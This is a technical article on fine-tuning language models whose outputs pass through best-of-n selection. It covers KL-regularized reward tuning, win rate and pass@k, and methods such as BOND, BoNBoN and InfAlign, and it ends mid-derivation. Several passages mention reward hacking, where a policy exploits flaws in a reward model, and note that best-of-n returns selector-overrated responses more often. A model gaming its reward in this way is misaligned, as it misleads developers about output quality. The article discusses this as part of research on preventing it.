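# Fine-tuning language models for best-of-n selection at inference

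## Background on reward tuning and best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection improves a language model's output without changing the model. The system draws n responses to one prompt, a scorer ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. In reward tuning, developers adjust the model's parameters until its responses tend to score well. A system can use both, tuning first and selecting afterwards, but the usual tuning objective scores each response on its own. Since 2024, several research groups have asked how to tune a model whose responses will go through selection.

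### Policies, rewards and divergence

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a given prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over all responses y. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

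Reward tuning starts from a reference policy, π₀, a language model that developers have trained to predict the next token on very large corpora and then fine-tuned to follow instructions, as Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues describe in *BOND* (2024). A reward model, usually another neural network, then scores the quality of response y to prompt x with a number r(x, y). It is trained on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The commonly used Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ at σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 88% when y₁'s reward is higher by 2.

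Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, point out that preference judgements determine the reward only up to a monotone transformation. Any change of scale that preserves the ranking of responses is consistent with the same judgements.

The other ingredient is a measure of how far tuning has moved the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a tuned policy π from the reference policy is

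KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))], with y drawn from π.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the tuned policy and its probability under the reference policy, with responses drawn from the tuned policy. It is zero only when the two policies are identical. If tuning kept a tenth of the reference policy's probability mass, scaled it up tenfold and discarded the rest, the divergence would be log 10, or about 2.3.

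### The KL-regularized objective and its optimum

Standard reward tuning looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), with y drawn from π.

The first term is the expected reward of one response. The second penalizes drift away from the reference policy, and the positive constant β controls the strength of the penalty. Sessa and colleagues justify the penalty as a way to limit both the forgetting of abilities the model acquired earlier and reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model.

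This problem has an exact solution, the KL-regularized optimum:

π_opt(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The normalizer Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over responses from the reference policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, show in one line why nothing does better. Substituting the formula back into the objective turns it into

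β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_opt.

To see the effect of β, suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy is correct about 23% of the time with β = 1, 45% with β = 0.5, and 86% with β = 0.25. As β grows without limit, the optimal policy returns to the reference policy. As β shrinks to zero, only the highest-reward response keeps any probability, as Amini, Vieira and colleagues note in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024). At every β, two responses with equal reward keep the ratio of probabilities that the reference policy gave them, so if many responses tie for the highest reward, as correct answers do here, they all remain in their original proportions.

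In practice nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible string. Developers instead approximate the optimum with reinforcement learning, sampling responses and adjusting the parameters to make those with a higher penalized reward more likely. Dai and Du describe a known bias in this approximation, in which a trained policy that cannot match π_opt exactly may concentrate on a few of π_opt's high-probability regions and drop others. Dropping them matters little when a user receives one response, but more when a system draws sixteen and selects the best.

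### Best-of-n and the selector

Best-of-n draws n independent responses from a policy and returns the one that the selector scores highest. The procedure has a simple distribution if no two responses tie and each single response is improbable. Let F(x, y) be the probability that a random response from the reference policy scores below y (this rank, with ties counting half, is the calibrated reward of later work). Best-of-n then returns y with probability

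n · π₀(y | x) · F(x, y)^(n−1).

Any of the n draws could be y, which accounts for the factor n, and the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. With n = 16, the top-ranked response becomes 16 times as likely, while a response at the median falls to about 1/2000 of its original probability.

The sample count n therefore controls much the same trade-off as β does in tuning. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains that a larger n yields a higher reward but moves the output distribution further from the original. Gui and colleagues put that distance at log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16. Best-of-n has the advantage of requiring no training of the language model. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that when preferences change, only the reward model needs an update. The drawback is slower generation at deployment.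 Amini and colleagues estimate that throughput falls by a factor of n even when the samples are drawn in parallel.

Best-of-n depends on its selector, which varies with the task. In dialogue and creative writing, no procedure can check a response against a correct answer, so a learned reward model ranks the responses. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe this as standard practice and best-of-n as widely used. They also restate the main worry about best-of-n, that a large n gives more chances to find responses that the reward model overrates.

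Selectors for code can be stricter because they can run each candidate program. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites AlphaCode as an early example. AlphaCode sampled many programs, filtered them by their behaviour, and clustered them to choose a small set for submission. Where reliable tests exist, the selector can judge each program's correctness with high accuracy.

In mathematical reasoning, the selector is often a learned verifier, a model trained to judge worked solutions. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) evaluated verifiers by drawing between 1 and 128 solutions per problem from four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, then counting how often the selected solution was correct. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek et al., 2026) found that selection quality often limits the gains from parallel sampling in mathematics and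 code, and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters solely to choose among candidate solutions.

These works document research practice on benchmarks. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) claims more broadly that developers rarely use a tuned model as it is and typically add some procedure at inference time. It supports this claim with research papers, however, and it remains unclear how many requests to commercial products pass through best-of-n.

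### Win rate, pass@k and max@k

Since the scale of a learned reward is partly arbitrary, evaluators often compare policies by win rate, the probability that a response from one policy scores higher than a response from the other to the same prompt, with a tie counting half. Two identical policies have a win rate of 50%. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n from the reference policy beats a single response from that policy with probability n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. This is because each of the n + 1 independent draws is equally likely to score highest, and n of them belong to best-of-n. Gui and colleagues count a tie as a full win, but their proof assumes that ties do not occur.

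Comparing the best of n draws from one policy with a single draw from the other cannot show whether tuning helped a system that would have used selection anyway. Balashankar and colleagues therefore define the inference-time win rate, which applies the same procedure to both policies before comparing them. For best-of-4, it measures how often the best of four tuned responses beats the best of four reference responses.

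Tasks with right and wrong answers allow a more direct measure. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each response to a prompt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A 10% success rate on a prompt gives a pass@16 of about 81%. Pass@k for a benchmark is the average across its prompts, so it depends on how successes are spread across prompts as well as on the average success rate. A model that succeeds 20% of the time on half of the prompts and never on the rest also has an average success rate of 10%, but its pass@16 is only about 49%, because extra draws don't help on prompts it never solves. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges that pass@k is lenient but describes it as especially useful for difficult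 problems that allow repeated attempts.

Pass@k also assumes that something can recognize the correct response. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, note that best-of-n accuracy and pass@n are the same when the selector is the ground truth. With a learned verifier, the two can differ widely. Their starting model, Google's small Gemma 2B, had a pass@32 of 60.0% on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, but a best-of-32 accuracy of only 26.8%. The verifier chose a wrong solution on more than half of the problems where at least one of the 32 candidates was correct.

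Many rewards come in degrees, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) extends pass@k to these rewards with max@k, the expected highest reward among k samples. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 0.9 on 30% of its responses and 0.2 on the rest. The expected reward of one response is 0.41, whereas max@4 is about 0.73, because at least one of four samples earns 0.9 about 76% of the time. When every reward is 0 or 1, max@k equals pass@k.

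### Imitating selection and training for selection

Two research projects start from best-of-n and produce different models. Papers on one regularly cite the other, and their similar names make the projects easy to confuse.

Best-of-n distillation trains a policy so that one sample from it resembles the best-of-n output of the reference policy, which avoids drawing n samples at inference. Best-of-n is a good target by the common standard of win rate at a given KL divergence from the reference policy. Gui and colleagues calculate that no policy with the same divergence can exceed its win rate by as much as one percentage point. Their method, BoNBoN, draws n responses per prompt and trains on both the highest-scored and the lowest-scored, because fine-tuning on the winners alone brought only marginal improvement.

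BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, relies on the best-of-n distribution being the optimum of a KL-regularized objective. The objective's reward is the logarithm of the rank F, apart from a small correction for repeated responses, and its β is 1/(n − 1). BOND can also work in rounds, because best-of-2 applied to a policy that already imitates best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4 from the original policy.

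Amini and colleagues' variational best-of-n fits the same target by minimizing the trained policy's KL divergence from it. They tested it by steering a model toward positive film reviews, and plotted reward against KL divergence for several fine-tuning methods. Their method produced half of the points on the frontier, where no other point offered more reward for less divergence. Actual best-of-n sampling still did better than any of the fine-tuned models, so reducing the computation meant some loss in performance.

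Training for selection keeps best-of-n at inference and optimizes the policy that the n responses are drawn from. Chow and colleagues choose the policy π that maximizes the expected true reward of the response best-of-n selects from its samples. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) generalizes this objective to the expected utility of a whole set of k responses. The aim is a better selected response for the same n, with the same compute at deployment as ordinary best-of-n. Chow and colleagues give the example of a mathematics problem that a model may attempt several times. Training the model to explore diverse strategies may then be better than having every sample repeat its single best attempt. Dai and Du explain that the policy does not have to place most of its probability on good responses, because one good response among the n is enough.

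A developer can also draw n samples from a distilled policy and select the best. However, the distillation objective rewards each sample individually for resembling a best-of-n winner and does not account for how the n samples complement one another. The ordinary KL-regularized objective doesn't either, so a policy tuned to it can be suboptimal when best-of-n selection follows.

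## Why the KL-regularized optimum stops being optimal under selection

The KL-regularized optimum solves the standard tuning problem exactly, so if it does badly under best-of-n, the cause must be the objective. Standard tuning maximizes the average quality of responses, whereas a best-of-n system benefits only from the best of its n responses.

### From the average response to the best of n

Standard tuning scores each sample separately, so a response's value does not depend on what else the policy might have generated.

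Under best-of-n, a bad response does no harm if another of the n is good, and a second excellent response adds nothing. So the value of a response depends on the other responses the policy tends to produce.

The highest reward depends mainly on the upper tail of the policy's rewards. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let G(t) be the probability that a single response earns at most t. All n responses earn at most t with probability G(t)^n, so the expected reward of the best one is

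1 − ∫₀¹ G(t)^n dt.

Let G(t) be the probability that a response's reward is at most t. With n = 1, the expected reward of the selected response is the policy's average reward. As n grows, G(t)^n falls toward zero except where G(t) is close to 1, so lower rewards have less influence on the result. If no two responses tie, about half of best-of-4 winners come from the top 16% of the policy's responses, and about half of best-of-16 winners come from the top 4%.

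One policy can therefore have the higher average reward while another has the higher best-of-n reward. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) argue in *Compute Aligned Training* that this happens in practice. They argue that training on the expected reward of a single output pushes a model toward a narrow set of safe, high-probability outputs, while best-of-n can benefit from outputs that are improbable but very good.

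### A safe approach and a risky one

In a constructed example, a model can attempt a task in two ways. The safe approach always earns a reward of 0.5. The risky approach earns 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, so it averages 0.3. The reference policy takes the risky approach half the time. Tuning can change how often the model takes each approach, but not how often the risky approach succeeds. The selector scores every finished response correctly.

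With β = 0.1, the KL-regularized optimum multiplies the probability of the safe approach by e^(0.5/0.1) = e⁵ and that of the risky approach by e^(0.3/0.1) = e³, and then normalizes. The two approaches start at equal probability, so the tuned policy takes the risky one with probability

e³ / (e³ + e⁵) = 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.119.

A single response from this policy has an expected reward of 0.881 × 0.5 + 0.119 × 0.3 = 0.476, compared with 0.400 for the reference policy, so tuning has worked by the standard measure.

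To find the best-of-n value, let q be the probability of the risky approach. A single response earns 1 with probability 0.3q and 0 with probability 0.7q. The best of n falls half a point short of 1 if no response succeeds, and a further half point short if all n responses earn 0. The expected reward of the best response is therefore

V(q) = 1 − ½(1 − 0.3q)^n − ½(0.7q)^n.

For n = 4, the reference policy gets 1 − ½(0.85)⁴ − ½(0.35)⁴ = 0.731. The KL-regularized optimum gets 1 − ½(0.964)⁴ − ½(0.083)⁴ = 0.568, so tuning makes the deployed system worse. The mirror image of this optimum, a policy that takes the risky approach 88.1% of the time, has the same KL divergence from the reference policy, 0.33, and gets 0.781.

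| Policy | Risky approach | One sample | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularized optimum | 11.9% | 0.476 | 0.532 | 0.568 | 0.721 |
| Reference policy | 50.0% | 0.400 | 0.578 | 0.731 | 0.963 |
| Mirror image | 88.1% | 0.324 | 0.539 | 0.781 | 0.996 |

The tuned policy falls behind the reference policy as soon as the system draws two samples. Changing β would not help, because the KL-regularized optimum takes the risky approach with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(0.2/β)), which is always below the reference policy's one half. The best-of-4 value rises with q until q reaches 81.4%, so every policy that this objective can produce does worse than no tuning.

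A policy that always takes the risky approach, however, has a best-of-4 value of 0.760, below the peak of 0.784 at q = 81.4%. All four of its attempts fail 24% of the time, and an occasional safe response reduces the loss when the risky attempts fail. Exactly three risky attempts and one safe one would raise the value to 0.829, but independent draws from one policy cannot guarantee that split. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* addresses this limit by training several policies jointly and drawing one response from each.

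### What the mismatch requires

The two objectives have the same optimum when the policy can put all its probability on the best response without a penalty. Always giving that response is optimal with one sample or with n. Any policy that sometimes gives a worse response scores lower on both objectives, because all n samples might be worse. The optima can differ when there is a KL penalty, when the policy is limited in what it can represent, or when the selector has information that the policy lacks.

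A KL penalty alone can make the KL-regularized optimum suboptimal under selection. Suppose that tuning in the example above could also favor successful risky attempts over failed ones. The reference policy then produces successes (15%), safe responses (50%) and failures (35%). With β = 0.1, the KL-regularized optimum succeeds 97.8% of the time, at a divergence of 1.76, and its best-of-4 value is almost exactly 1. But the policy that maximizes best-of-4 value minus the same penalty succeeds only 54.6% of the time. It reaches a best-of-4 value of 0.978 at a divergence of 0.42, because four draws usually include a success. In this version, the KL-regularized optimum correctly shifts probability toward successes, but much too far. A developer could correct most of the error by raising β, since a KL-regularized optimum with a divergence of 0.42 has a best-of-4 value of 0.969.

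Adjusting β works less well across prompts of different difficulty. Take a task with right and wrong answers, and let p be the tuned policy's success rate on a prompt. The KL-regularized optimum adds the same amount, 1/β, to the log-odds of success on every prompt. If the objective is pass@n minus the KL penalty, the optimal addition is

n(1 − p)^(n−1) / β,

which depends on the prompt. Ousherovitch and Tewari obtain the factor n(1 − p)^(n−1) as the weight that a training example should receive in reinforcement learning for pass@n. For n = 100 it is about 37 at a success rate of 1% and practically zero at 50%. They point out that raising a model's success rate from 50% to 90% barely changes pass@100, because success was already virtually certain. Standard training nevertheless keeps pushing the success rate up on such prompts.

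Even without a KL penalty, the standard optimum can fall short under best-of-n selection if the policy can represent only some distributions. In the safe-or-risky example, the standard optimum without the penalty always takes the safe approach and has a best-of-4 value of 0.5. Walder and Karkhanis give a continuous example, in which the policy draws a number x from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation of 0.1, and training can change only the mean. The reward is x² for x between 0 and 1 and zero elsewhere. An unrestricted policy would always answer 1, but this one has to spread its draws, so the best mean for a single sample is some way below 1. With k samples, one draw just below 1 is enough, so the best mean moves closer to 1 as k rises, even though more draws then exceed 1 and get no reward.

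By contrast, the optima converge in a test with no KL penalty and a policy that can give any action any probability. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* reports this simulation, which has 100 possible actions, each with a fixed reward drawn from a normal distribution. Training on the average reward also improved pass@k, but training on pass@k itself improved it significantly faster and gained more reward for a given KL divergence from the starting policy. Even when the optima are the same, the choice of objective matters if training stops early or if divergence must be kept small.

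Because one set of parameters has to serve every prompt, a real language model may have to trade pass@1 against pass@64, which a policy without limits would not need to do. Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B-Instruct on the answers to problems from the MATH benchmark, without worked solutions or reinforcement learning. All versions had two epochs of ordinary training, after which some continued with a loss designed for a particular number of samples. The version trained for 64 samples had a pass@64 of 67.6%, compared with 59.8% for ordinary training, and a pass@1 of 13.5%, compared with 15.8%. The standard errors were about 2 points at 64 samples and 1.5 at one, so the gain in pass@64 is fairly secure, but the drop in pass@1 could be noise.

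The effect of selection also depends on the selector's information. A program that runs candidate code against tests can recognize a working solution that the model could not identify while writing it. Chow and colleagues allow for such a difference in their objective by keeping the selector's score separate from the true reward, because the selector is usually a model trained to predict that reward. In the safe-or-risky example, the risky approach helps under selection only because the selector can pick out its successes. If the selector could recognize only which approach a response took, and preferred the safe one for its higher average, the best-of-4 value would be 0.5 − 0.2q⁴. This value falls as q rises, so the KL-regularized optimum would again beat the reference policy (0.500 against 0.488).

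Balashankar and colleagues object that Chow and colleagues' reinforcement learning objective has no KL term, which makes its optimal solution degenerate and unsuitable where a model must keep its other abilities. The objection holds for a policy with unlimited capacity, which would learn to give the best response every time. But Chow and colleagues note that language models often fail at reasoning because they cannot draw complex inferences, and favor varied attempts for that reason. Their case for training with selection in mind therefore depends on the model's limits, whereas Balashankar and colleagues' case depends mainly on the KL penalty.

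### The inference-time win rate as an objective

Balashankar and colleagues (ICML 2025) gave a general version of the mismatch argument. They treat an inference-time procedure as a map T that takes the policy π to T(π), the distribution of responses that users receive. For best-of-n, T(π) follows the formula given earlier for the reference policy, with π in place of π₀ and each response ranked among the policy's own responses. Tuning changes both the probability π(y) and the distribution of responses that y must beat to be selected.

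To compare a tuned policy with the reference policy π₀, let C(y) be the probability that y scores higher than a response from T(π₀), with ties counting half. The inference-time win rate is the average of C over the responses that the tuned system returns:

W(π) = Σ C(y) · T(π)(y), summed over all responses y.

In the safe-or-risky example, the KL-regularized optimum has an ordinary win rate of 57.6% against the reference policy but a best-of-4 win rate of only 33.5%. The mirror-image policy has win rates of 42.4% and 57.9%, respectively. An evaluator who compared single samples would choose the wrong policy for a system that uses best-of-4.

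Balashankar and colleagues then replace the expected reward in the standard objective and maximize

W(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

If T leaves the policy unchanged, C is the calibrated reward and W is the ordinary win rate.

### A suitable reward exists

Lemma 1 in Balashankar and colleagues holds for any reference policy, reward model, procedure and positive β. It establishes that some reward R exists for which ordinary KL-regularized training has the same solution as the new objective. The proof is short. Let π* be a policy that maximizes the new objective, and define

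R(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π₀(y)).

The KL-regularized optimum for this reward is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β), which is π*(y). The ratio π*(y)/π₀(y) never divides a positive probability by zero, because the KL divergence would be infinite if π* gave any probability to a response that π₀ rules out.

This proof defines the reward R from the solution π*, so a developer would need to know π* before writing R down. The same construction would work for any policy with a finite divergence from π₀, including a very bad one. Still, the lemma shows that, in principle, a developer who wants to allow for selection can keep the same KL-regularized algorithm and change only the reward.

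Theorem 1 says more about what that reward must be. Its derivation uses a Lagrange multiplier α to enforce the condition that the probabilities sum to one. At the optimum, the derivative of the objective with respect to each probability π(y) must be zero:

∂W/∂π(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + α = 0.

Let R(y) stand for ∂W/∂π(y) evaluated at π*. Solving for π(y) and absorbing the constants into the normalizer gives two equations that have to hold together:

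π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

R(y) = Σ C(z) · ∂T(π)(z)/∂π(y), summed over all responses z and evaluated at π = π*.

The reward of a response is thus the gain in inference-time win rate from making that response slightly more likely. Without selection, this gain is C(y) for any policy. Under best-of-n, it depends on what other responses the policy produces, so the reward and the optimal policy depend on each other.

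The safe-or-risky example illustrates this if we replace win rate with expected best-of-4 reward, which leaves the rest of the derivation unchanged. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy takes the risky approach 73.0% of the time. Its best-of-4 value is 0.780 and its divergence is 0.11, a third of the mirror-image policy's. By Lemma 1, the risky approach must receive a reward 0.1 × log(0.730/0.270) ≈ 0.10 higher than the safe approach. The slope of V(q) at q = 0.730 is also about 0.10, as Theorem 1 requires. The original reward for the risky approach is 0.20 lower than for the safe one, so correcting the mismatch means reversing their order.

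Theorem 1 suggests an algorithm that alternates between the two equations, updating the policy for a fixed reward and then the reward for the new policy. Balashankar and colleagues note that computing the reward requires a sum over all possible responses, which is impractical for a language model, and that it is unclear whether the process reaches the optimum. In the example, the process does not converge. Starting from the reference policy, it sets the probability of the risky approach to 95.6%, then 11.7%, 99.5% and 6.5%, and it continues to swing between the extremes because each update treats the reward as fixed and overshoots.

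Despite this instability, the best-of-n problem has a single optimum, because the best-of-n value is a concave function of the policy and the KL penalty makes the whole objective strictly concave. Averaging each new policy with the previous one makes the alternation settle at 73.0%. The sum over all responses is still infeasible to compute, so Balashankar and colleagues' practical method searches among simple functions of the calibrated reward instead.

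### Where to charge the KL penalty

The new objective measures performance after selection but applies the KL penalty to the policy before selection. Selection can change the divergence from the reference considerably. In the safe-or-risky example, the KL-regularized optimum and its mirror image both have a divergence of 0.33 from the reference policy. With best-of-4 applied to both the tuned and reference policies, the divergence between their selected outputs is 0.29 for the KL-regularized optimum and 0.42 for its mirror image.

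Balashankar and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that the penalty preserves abilities the model acquired earlier. They prove a version of this for log-linear models, in which the logarithm of a response's probability is a linear function of the parameters, apart from a normalizing term. For these models, maximizing reward with a KL penalty toward the fine-tuned starting model gives the same result as training on the original fine-tuning data and the reward together. Neural language models are not log-linear in their weights, so the theorem supports this interpretation but doesn't prove it for them.

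Their other argument, a practical one, is that a penalty on the selected output would protect the model's behavior under only one sampling procedure. An attacker may sample a model many times and keep the least safe response, while other users run the same model through quite different procedures. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret KL-regularized tuning in a way that fits penalizing the policy instead. If tuning is an approximate form of Bayesian inference, the reference policy acts as a prior distribution over responses and the reward acts as evidence that updates it. The penalty then belongs on the distribution being updated, which is the policy.

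A developer could instead apply the penalty to the selected output, using KL(T(π) ‖ T(π₀)). Balashankar and colleagues observe that a change of variables then reduces the problem to the standard one. For best-of-n without ties, the developer would find the ideal distribution of selected responses, then recover the policy that produces it by taking the nth root of the cumulative distribution of rewards. Moving the penalty simplifies the mathematics, but the resulting policy still differs from the one that standard tuning gives, so the developer still needs to train for selection.

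Whether the KL penalty should apply to the policy or to the selected responses depends on the harm it is supposed to prevent. If the concern is forgetting, it should apply to the policy, because a model that has lost an ability has lost it for every use. The case for penalizing the policy is weaker for reward hacking, which Sessa and colleagues gave as a second reason for the penalty. If a policy has a 1% chance of writing something that the selector wrongly scores above everything else, best-of-16 returns such a response about 15% of the time, and a penalty on the policy alone does not account for the increase. A developer who relies on the KL term to limit reward hacking would also need to measure how far the selected responses have drifted.

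## Calibrating and transforming the reward for best-of-n

Lemma 1 guarantees that some reward makes ordinary training optimal under selection, but computing that reward directly requires summing over every possible response. Balashankar and colleagues narrow the search to rewards that depend only on a response's rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. They call their method InfAlign-CTRL, for calibrate-and-transform reinforcement learning.

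Before training, the developer draws K responses to each training prompt from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and stores the scores. When the policy in training produces a response, the program estimates its rank as the fraction of the K stored scores that its score beats, counting ties as half. A response that beats 87 out of 100 has an estimated rank of 0.87. The program then applies a function Φ to the rank, chosen for the procedure that will run at deployment, and uses the result as the reward in ordinary KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Balashankar and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this step. Existing training code still works because only the reward changes.

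### Ranks instead of scores

The calibrated reward of a response is its exact rank, which the estimate approaches as K grows. It lies between 0 and 1 and never reverses the reward model's ordering.

Applying a strictly increasing function to the reward doesn't change the ranks of the responses, so the arbitrary scale of a learned reward no longer matters when ranks are used. With raw rewards, multiplying all the scores for a prompt by three has the same effect on the KL-regularized optimum as dividing β by three. A prompt with widely spread scores is therefore optimized more strongly than one whose scores are close together, even if nothing in the preference data justifies this. Computing the ranks separately for each prompt removes this difference.

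The effect appears in real reward models. Balashankar and colleagues took 10 prompts from a dataset of helpfulness dialogues, drew 100 reference responses to each, and plotted each response's reward against its rank. If the model were calibrated, the points would lie on a diagonal. For most prompts they were far from it, and the size of the deviation varied by prompt.

If no two responses tie, the ranks of the reference policy's responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for any model, prompt or reward. This is because a response has a rank of at most u exactly when it is in the lowest-scoring fraction u of the reference policy's output, and the policy produces such a response with probability u.

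The normalizer Z(x), which is intractable for a raw reward, therefore has a simple formula. When the reward is the plain rank, Z(x) is the average of exp(u/β) over uniform u, which is β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) use this formula to replace reinforcement learning with a regression that fits the policy's log-probabilities to known targets. They calculate that estimating Z(x) from samples instead would take about 10⁴⁰ samples to get a reasonable signal when rewards are normally distributed and β = 0.1.

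Their experiments are independent evidence that ranks work as rewards, although they tested single responses, not selection. On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed 20.9% of the test cases on average before tuning and 32.7% after. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses, reached 30.2%. In chat, the method did best on most measures with the Llama model but about as well as the other methods with Mistral 7B.

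Ranking discards the size of the differences between responses. If the reference policy always gives nearly equivalent answers to a prompt, the spread of ranks is the same as if it gave some excellent answers and some terrible ones. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting reward shape may not be the best for every task. The transformation Φ can change the shape, but only in the same way for all prompts.

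### Why a toy model is enough

Choosing Φ by trial and error on a language model would require a full training run for every candidate. Balashankar and colleagues avoid this for inference-time procedures that they call calibrated, which multiply each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its rank among the responses of the policy in use, and then normalize. Best-of-n is calibrated because its factor is the rank raised to the power n − 1.

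By Theorem 2, if the procedure is calibrated and no two responses tie, the KL divergence and the inference-time win rate of the trained policy depend only on Φ, β and the procedure. The language model and the reward drop out of both. The reason is that every quantity involved can be written in terms of the rank u. Reference responses have uniform ranks. The KL-regularized optimum for the reward Φ(u) multiplies the probability of rank u by exp(Φ(u)/β), so the ranks of its responses have the density

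f(u) = exp(Φ(u)/β) / ∫₀¹ exp(Φ(v)/β) dv.

The KL divergence follows from f alone. The procedure then reorders probability by rank within each policy, which also needs no information beyond f.

A developer can therefore choose Φ and β by replacing the language model with a generator that draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses it as the reward. A Φ and β that work well for this generator will give the same win rate and divergence on any language model that reaches its KL-regularized optimum.

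That condition is hard to meet because real training only approximates the optimum. The theorem also assumes that no responses tie, but when the reward only marks answers right or wrong, all correct responses tie with each other, as do all wrong ones. If the reference policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p, every correct response has rank 1 − p/2 and every wrong one has rank (1 − p)/2. The gap is one half for any p, so using the plain rank as the reward adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every prompt, as the raw reward also does.

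A steep Φ changes this by making the gap between correct and wrong responses shrink as the success rate p rises. With Φ(u) = u⁷, the gap is 0.96 at p = 1%, 0.13 at 50% and 0.02 at 90%. The ideal addition for pass@4 is proportional to (1 − p)³, which falls similarly, from 0.97 to 0.125 to 0.001. A transformation derived assuming no ties can thus still direct effort toward hard prompts when there are many ties, though its guarantee no longer holds.

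### The win rate formula and the best transformation

Let F(u) be the probability that a response from the tuned policy has a rank of at most u, measured against the reference policy. The best of n tuned responses has a rank of at most u with probability F(u)^n. The best of n reference responses has the density n·u^(n−1). The tuned side loses when its best response ranks below the reference side's best, so by Theorem 3 its best-of-n win rate is

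W = 1 − n ∫₀¹ F(u)^n · u^(n−1) du.

If tuning changes nothing, F(u) = u and W is one half. Each value of β gives one divergence and one win rate, so varying β traces a curve of the win rate that a given Φ can achieve at each divergence.

Corollary 2 gives the best Φ for best-of-n, as a pair of equations that must hold together:

Φ(u) = −n² ∫ᵤ¹ F(v)^(n−1) · v^(n−1) dv

f(u) ∝ exp(Φ(u)/β), where F is the cumulative distribution of f.

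The first equation is Theorem 1's reward, worked out for the toy generator. Extra probability at rank u raises the cumulative distribution F at every rank above u, and a higher F lowers the win rate. The integral adds up this loss, so it has a minus sign. The loss shrinks as u rises and is zero at the top rank, so Φ increases with rank. Φ is never positive, but only differences between its values affect the optimum.

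Balashankar and colleagues solve the two equations by iteration and call the result *bon_fp*, for best-of-n fixed point. On the toy generator, each step involves only functions of one variable. The solution depends on both n and β, so a developer who changes the strength of the KL penalty should also recompute Φ.

For practical use, Balashankar and colleagues prefer a simpler family, Φ(u) = e^(tu), where t > 0 sets how strongly the reward favors the top ranks. On the toy generator at n = 4, bon_fp had the best trade-off between win rate and divergence, and e^(10u) was almost as good. At n = 2, e^(5u) came equally close to bon_fp. The plain rank and its logarithm, which are optimal or nearly optimal for single responses, did worse at both values of n.

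### The best transformation under light tuning

Corollary 2 has no closed-form solution in general, but it has one when the policy stays close to the reference. The derivation of this limit, and the figures that follow from it, go beyond Balashankar and colleagues' own analysis. If tuning is light, F(v) is approximately v, and the first equation becomes

Φ(u) ≈ −n² ∫ᵤ¹ v^(2n−2) dv = (n²/(2n − 1)) · (u^(2n−1) − 1).

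Apart from constants, the best reward is u^(2n−1), which is the plain rank u at n = 1, u³ at n = 2 and u⁷ at n = 4.

The exponent can also be found by counting. A best-of-n comparison involves 2n responses, n from each side. Fix one of the tuned side's responses at rank u, and let the other 2n − 1 come from policies that are practically the same. The fixed response outscores all of them with probability u^(2n−1), and its side then wins. Otherwise the top response is equally likely to be any of the other 2n − 1, of which n − 1 are on the tuned side. The tuned side's chance of winning is therefore

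u^(2n−1) + (1 − u^(2n−1)) · (n − 1)/(2n − 1),

which rises in proportion to u^(2n−1). At n = 4, a response at the median of the reference policy comes out on top less than 1% of the time, so making it more likely achieves almost nothing. Ousherovitch and Tewari derive a related weight for best-of-n, n·P^(n−1), where P is the share of the policy's own responses that score lower. It covers only the n − 1 competitors on the same side, and they multiply it by the usual training signal for the response, which still carries the size of the reward.

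How much does a developer lose by using a different Φ? Under light tuning, the density of the trained policy is approximately

f(u) ≈ 1 + (Φ(u) − mean of Φ)/β.

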